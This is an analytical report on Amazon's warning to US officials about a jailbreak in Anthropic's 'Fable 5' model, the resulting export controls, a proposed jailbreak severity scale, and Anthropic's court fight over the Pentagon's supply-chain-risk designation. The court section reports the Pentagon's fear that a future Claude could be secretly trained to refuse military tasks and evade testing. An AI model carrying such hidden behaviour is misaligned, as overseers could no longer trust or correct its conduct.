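- Government testers get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them.
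- Anthropic tells officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and shares the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research, and helps to develop a voluntary standard for the industry.

Officials reportedly first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which most experts consider impossible. They settled for a fix to one weakness and a larger role in testing future models. Some of the commitments extended work that Anthropic had already been doing with the government for nearly two years, so it is hard to say how much officials gained from the controls.

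Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion, since much weaker models could do the same things. The scale would have been useful in June, when officials had no agreed way to compare Amazon's warning with Anthropic's reply. It also gives three companies that both own shares in Anthropic and compete with it a part in deciding how to rate the severity of jailbreaks in its models.

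### Why Amazon might have gone to the government

Amazon may have acted out of concern for its customers, whose systems attackers might target with Fable 5. Its only public explanation, that governments consult it about security risks, is consistent with that motive. So is its decision to tell Anthropic first, which Herrera and Nolan report as fact. But Chris Wysopal, a founder of the security company Veracode, said that the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the developer and let it fix the problem (quoted in Roytburg 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). Amazon went to the government within two days of the model's release, which left Anthropic little time to fix it.

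Amazon may have given its warning in response to a government request. A source familiar with the company's discussions told Politico that the government had asked for feedback on the new model, though Nolan notes that it is unclear whether this request led to the tests. The warning sounds unprompted in Herrera and Nolan's later account, in which Jassy brought up the finding during a call about something else. Both accounts could be accurate if officials had asked Amazon's security staff for their views and Jassy then mentioned the results. Both also come from people familiar with Amazon and make the company look less like an accuser. A dated request from the government would be much better evidence than either account.

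Herrera and Nolan also report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. Amazon's later work on the severity scale, which is meant for all developers, is consistent with that. If this was his main message, officials did not act on it. They restricted only one company, and one official told Axios that other models did not pose the same kind of threat.

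Rivalry is the most cynical explanation. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon would often see Anthropic as an enemy because it sells competing models. Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group added that a setback for the leading lab does little harm to Amazon, which is losing the race to build the best models.

Amazon's finances make it hard to believe that it was trying to damage a competitor. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so a stake like the one Amazon held in November would have lost about $1.4 billion for every 1% fall in that valuation. To offset the loss, Amazon's own models would have had to gain at least as much from the suspension of Fable 5, while customers could still use older Claude models or switch to OpenAI's. Roytburg reports that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter. Amazon's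 cloud business also lost a product it had been selling. A company hoping to damage a competitor would also have had little reason to warn it first.

An investment can also give a company a reason to report a flaw. Suppose a shutdown would cut Anthropic's value by 2% and a disastrous attack using Fable 5 would cut it by 30% (both figures are invented). A shareholder would gain from a report that caused a shutdown if the report made the attack less likely by more than about 7 percentage points. But telling Anthropic privately might have prevented such an attack without a shutdown, so Amazon's holdings explain its notice to Anthropic better than they explain Jassy's call to Bessent.

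Amazon may have made that call partly to gain goodwill with the government. It sells cloud services to federal agencies and wants officials to trust its advice. If other companies were about to report problems with Fable 5, staying silent would have been awkward for an investor whose researchers had already found one. Sacks later called the source of the warning a highly credible and trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, so Amazon probably gained some standing. That does not prove Jassy was seeking it, and no report connects the calls to a contract or any other favor.

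Jassy may also not have expected the government to respond so forcefully. It had never used export controls to halt a commercial model already in public use, and he first raised the finding on a call about another subject. After the order, Amazon stepped back from the negotiations. However, Herrera and Nolan thought it almost certain that Jassy knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration. Jassy also made a second call, to a cabinet secretary, and Amazon shared a written report. Even if he did not foresee the export controls, he must have expected officials to take the warning seriously.

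The most likely explanation combines several of these. Amazon's researchers found a real weakness, Jassy thought officials who relied on his company's advice should know about it, and he probably expected them to press Anthropic to fix it. The evidence is mostly from anonymous sources, and much of it comes from Amazon's side. Still, this explanation requires fewer unlikely assumptions than the idea that Amazon planned to harm a lab that was earning it billions.

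Jassy gave the warning even though Amazon had invested in Anthropic, and the investment may have made him more persuasive. Officials could have dismissed the same report from OpenAI as an attack by a competitor. Amazon was easier to believe because it stood to lose billions if Anthropic got into trouble. The finding did not depend on the investment, because Fable 5 was publicly available and any large company could have tested it.

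### Amazon and Anthropic after June

Anthropic did not name Amazon in its June 12 statement. On June 30 it said it had reviewed the report with Amazon's help, and it listed Amazon first among its partners on the severity scale. It still maintained that the finding involved only routine defensive work. The two companies thus still disagreed in public about the flaw, at least by implication, while working together on how to judge future flaws.

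Amazon's non-voting shares, of the kind described in Anthropic's registration statement, gave it few formal ways to raise concerns inside the lab. A director chosen by Amazon could have raised the flaw with the board and would have owed Anthropic a duty of loyalty. Jassy could only contact Anthropic's management as an outsider, and no such duty required him to keep the matter private.

Amazon's total investment in Anthropic rose from $13 billion in mid-June, according to GeekWire, to about $18 billion by the stock market listing in November. The increase may be weak evidence of how well the two companies were getting along, because Amazon's financing depends partly on Anthropic's targets for computing capacity.

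## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and what its investors did

In February 2026, more than three months before Amazon's warning about Fable 5, the Defense Department tried to stop every company that sells to the military from doing business with Anthropic. Of the four partner companies, only Microsoft is known to have filed its own court brief supporting Anthropic, although its stake in the lab was far smaller than Amazon's or Google's.

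### How a contract dispute became a blacklist

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had accepted both restrictions while giving Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

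That fall, the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier should have a veto over the military.

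On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both a danger to the military and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

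Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4. It was the first applied to an American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The supporting risk memo came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, who later joined the leadership of the White House's AI task force. On the day the designation arrived, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

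### Why the designation threatened partner companies

Hegseth's announcement went much further than the formal designation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so the announcement, taken literally, would have barred them from leasing computing power to Anthropic, buying its shares or reselling Claude to a hospital. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized such a ban. But Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, noted that the Pentagon could have enforced the ban by quietly denying future contracts to companies that ignored it.

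The formal designation kept Claude out of sensitive Pentagon systems and the products that contractors supplied for them. A cloud company could still sell Claude to a hospital. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to defense contractors' work.

Even under this narrower ban, a company that had built Claude into its own software would have to find every military product that used Claude, replace the model and show that the rebuilt product still met the contract. The effects also spread beyond defense. One Anthropic partner switched to another company's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026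 revenue by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut these estimates.

### What Microsoft's brief defended

Microsoft acted quickly. Anthropic sued on March 9, and on March 10 Microsoft (2026) asked the California court to suspend the designation for existing contracts. It made three main arguments:

- The Pentagon had allowed itself six months to replace Claude but had given its contractors no transition period. They would have to start rebuilding products at once, which could disrupt the military's own use of AI.
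- The government had never publicly used this power against an American company, and was now using it in a contract dispute. Technology companies would have to plan for the risk that a similar order could suddenly remove any supplier's product from their own.
- A pause would give Anthropic and the Pentagon time to reach an agreement. If they failed, the government could use ordinary procedures to end the relationship.

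Most of the brief thus objects to the government's method. It does not argue that the Pentagon violated Anthropic's right to free speech or ask the court to decide whether a supplier may insist on limits like Anthropic's.

Microsoft did partly support the limits themselves. It wrote that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, which is close to Anthropic's position. On weapons, it said only that autonomous machines should not be able to "independently start a war". This is much weaker than a ban on lethal autonomous warfare, because it would allow autonomous weapons to choose targets in a war that people had already started. Microsoft also presented both principles as ones the government already shared. This made the brief less confrontational, but the brief left out the disagreement over whether to write the limits into the contract.

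Washington Technology's *Microsoft takes Anthropic's side in DOD fight* (2026) reported that a Microsoft spokesperson publicly took the same position, saying that everyone involved shared "common goals" and needed time to find common ground.

In its brief, Microsoft told the court that it had built Anthropic's technology into products it offered to the Pentagon. It did not mention that it had promised four months earlier to invest in Anthropic. GeekWire saw the brief as a sign of the companies' deepening ties and of Microsoft's willingness to challenge the government at key moments. Both readings are plausible, but the interest Microsoft described to the court was that of a contractor facing immediate costs.

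### Support through trade associations

Amazon and Google could support Anthropic less visibly through trade associations. Four associations, TechNet, SIIA, CCIA and ITI, submitted a brief for Anthropic in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., on March 16. Amazon and Google belong to both TechNet and CCIA. A fuller version of the brief, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), followed in April.

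The associations went further than Microsoft. They argued that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a security finding, skipped steps that Congress required, left contractors unsure what the order covered, and probably violated Anthropic's First Amendment rights. They did not list the merits of Anthropic's two limits among their main reasons for supporting it, so a company could agree with all their arguments and still be willing to sell the Pentagon AI for autonomous weapons.

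Two of the lawyers on the associations' brief also signed Microsoft's. That suggests some coordination, but both clients may simply have wanted a firm that specializes in government contracts.

Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded partly by Amazon and Google, joined civil liberties organizations in a free-speech brief in Washington in March. It joined another in California in June, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). But it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and CCIA and SIIA opposed the Massachusetts audit rules in July. These groups were defending technology companies against government power in all these disputes, so their help in court is weak evidence that Amazon or Google agreed with Anthropic about safety.

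### What Amazon, Google and Nvidia did

None of the four partner companies filed a brief in its own name during the first six weeks of the Washington case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Microsoft filed its brief in the California case. The other three companies may still have made statements to the press or called Hegseth privately, which court files would not record.

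All three cloud companies kept selling Claude after the designation, and all four partner companies put more money into Anthropic later that year. Both helped Anthropic, but they were also profitable for the companies, so they do not show that the companies were willing to take a political risk for Anthropic.

| Company | Financial interest in Anthropic | Connection to the Pentagon | Known court support |
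|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Had promised up to $5bn; resells Claude | Cloud contractor; built Claude into products it offers the military | Its own brief on March 10 |
| Amazon | 14.6% at the November listing; resells Claude | Cloud contractor | Through trade associations |
| Google | 13.4% at the November listing; resells Claude | Cloud contractor; also supplies Gemini for GenAI.mil | Through trade associations |
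| Nvidia | Had promised up to $10bn; supplies chips | Does not resell Claude | No brief of its own known |

Google's interests were the most divided. The Pentagon had chosen Gemini as the first model for GenAI.mil, the same platform where it was negotiating to use Claude. Excluding Claude would hurt Google as a shareholder but could help it as a supplier. Hegseth told Amodei at their February meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. He did not name them, but publicly defending Anthropic's limits would have been awkward for any company hoping to replace Anthropic.

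### OpenAI and the employees

Within hours of the Pentagon cutting ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the military in Anthropic's place. Microsoft's brief cited that agreement as a sign that companies could negotiate terms on the disputed issues. Amodei, however, told his staff in a leaked memo that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". Anthropic had demanded limits on uses that the law allows, so the main question is whether OpenAI's terms impose any such limits.

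OpenAI, which gained from Anthropic's exclusion, also belongs to TechNet, a group that backed Anthropic in court. OpenAI's membership does not show that it supported the brief.

Some employees were more outspoken than their companies. On March 13, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington "in their personal capacities". In another brief, filed in California, 38 people from major AI companies argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from debating how AI could be catastrophically misused. These briefs are good evidence of concern among technical staff, but the signers did not speak for their employers, and it is unclear how Google's executives viewed the Washington brief.

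### Why one court ruled for Anthropic and another against it

Anthropic had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had used two laws, as Lawfare explained in its coverage of the California hearing. Anthropic won the August judgment, but not the whole dispute.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| What Anthropic challenged | A designation under section 3252, a defense procurement law, plus Trump's and Hegseth's February orders | A designation under section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
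| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the measures for the time being | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Later steps | The government's appeal against the March ruling was on hold in August, awaiting the Washington decision | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13; the case was still open in November |

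In California, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" that might sabotage a system. She saw no reason to infer from Anthropic's open refusal of a contract term that it would secretly corrupt its models.

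The evidence in her order supports that conclusion. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government later stopped relying on that claim. Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. While officials were calling Anthropic a threat, other parts of the government were talking to the company about using Mythos.

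The Pentagon's best argument is that Anthropic might train a future version of Claude to refuse certain military tasks, and that testing might miss the change. Two of the three judges in Washington accepted this. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such manipulation (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, Katsas had stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao had called Claude a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson criticized Hegseth's decision at the same hearing and later dissented.

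The two courts were applying different laws, but the Pentagon had justified both designations with nearly the same documents. Much of the courts' disagreement therefore seems to be about how far judges should trust the Pentagon's predictions. Any AI supplier could make hidden changes. Anthropic differed from the others because it had publicly disagreed with the Pentagon, and the Pentagon could have responded by buying from someone else.

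Both rulings can be in effect at once. Under the 2018 law, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. The California judgment blocks the other designation and the ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic outside their defense work. It also stops agencies from carrying out Trump's order. Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy Claude, and the Pentagon has since said it no longer uses Anthropic's products.

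Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the Washington decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full appeals court may well agree to hear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) lists three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. A rehearing would matter to the cloud companies as well as to Anthropic, because only the designation under the 2018 law still restricts what they can sell to the military.

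It is hard to say whether the industry's briefs affected either outcome. Lin quoted the trade associations and the 38 AI workers to show that the government's measures would discourage others from speaking. The government had not disputed that point, so the briefs probably did not decide the case. In Washington, the associations had told the judges that the designation was harming companies across the industry. In their April order, the judges nevertheless weighed national security against the risk of financial harm to "a single private company".

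### Whether defense contracts explain who spoke up

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all partners of Anthropic, but only Microsoft is known to have gone to court in its own name over the Pentagon's punishment of the company. All three had a similar reason to stay quiet, because they have shared the Pentagon's main cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, with Oracle since December 2022.

Shareholdings explain the difference even less well. If they determined political support, Amazon and Google should have defended Anthropic more openly than Microsoft did. Had the designation reduced Anthropic's value by 5%, a 14.6% stake like Amazon's would have lost about $7 billion, at the $965 billion valuation investors gave the lab a few months later. A $5 billion stake, the most Microsoft had promised to buy, would have lost $250 million. Microsoft also owned a much larger stake in OpenAI, which stood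 to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

Microsoft's use of Claude in its own products is a better explanation. An order against Anthropic meant that Microsoft immediately had to rebuild software it sold to the military. Amazon and Google may have faced less of this work, because their cloud customers can switch between several models. Microsoft's Pentagon contracts therefore gave it a reason to object as well as to be careful. If this explanation is right, Microsoft would ask for a transition period and clearer rules, which it did, and would say less about whether Anthropic's limits were right.

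Amazon and Google's conduct fits the theory of free-riding. Anthropic was already suing, with support from retired military officers, former judges, civil liberties groups and trade associations, so a brief from a shareholder would have added little. Microsoft could give a contractor's account of what the order would do to products the military was already using, which Anthropic could not.

Fear of retaliation could explain the same restraint. The trade associations told the California court that their members worried they could be treated similarly without warning. Filing through an association let a company object without putting its own name in front of Hegseth. Nothing in the court record shows whether companies were motivated by this fear or by a wish to free-ride, and a company could easily have had both motives.

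Microsoft does not appear to have lost its access to the president. Nadella attended the White House lunch in September, six months after the brief. But Microsoft had asked only for a pause and had praised the Pentagon's mission throughout, so its experience is weak evidence of what would have happened to a partner that openly defended Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons.
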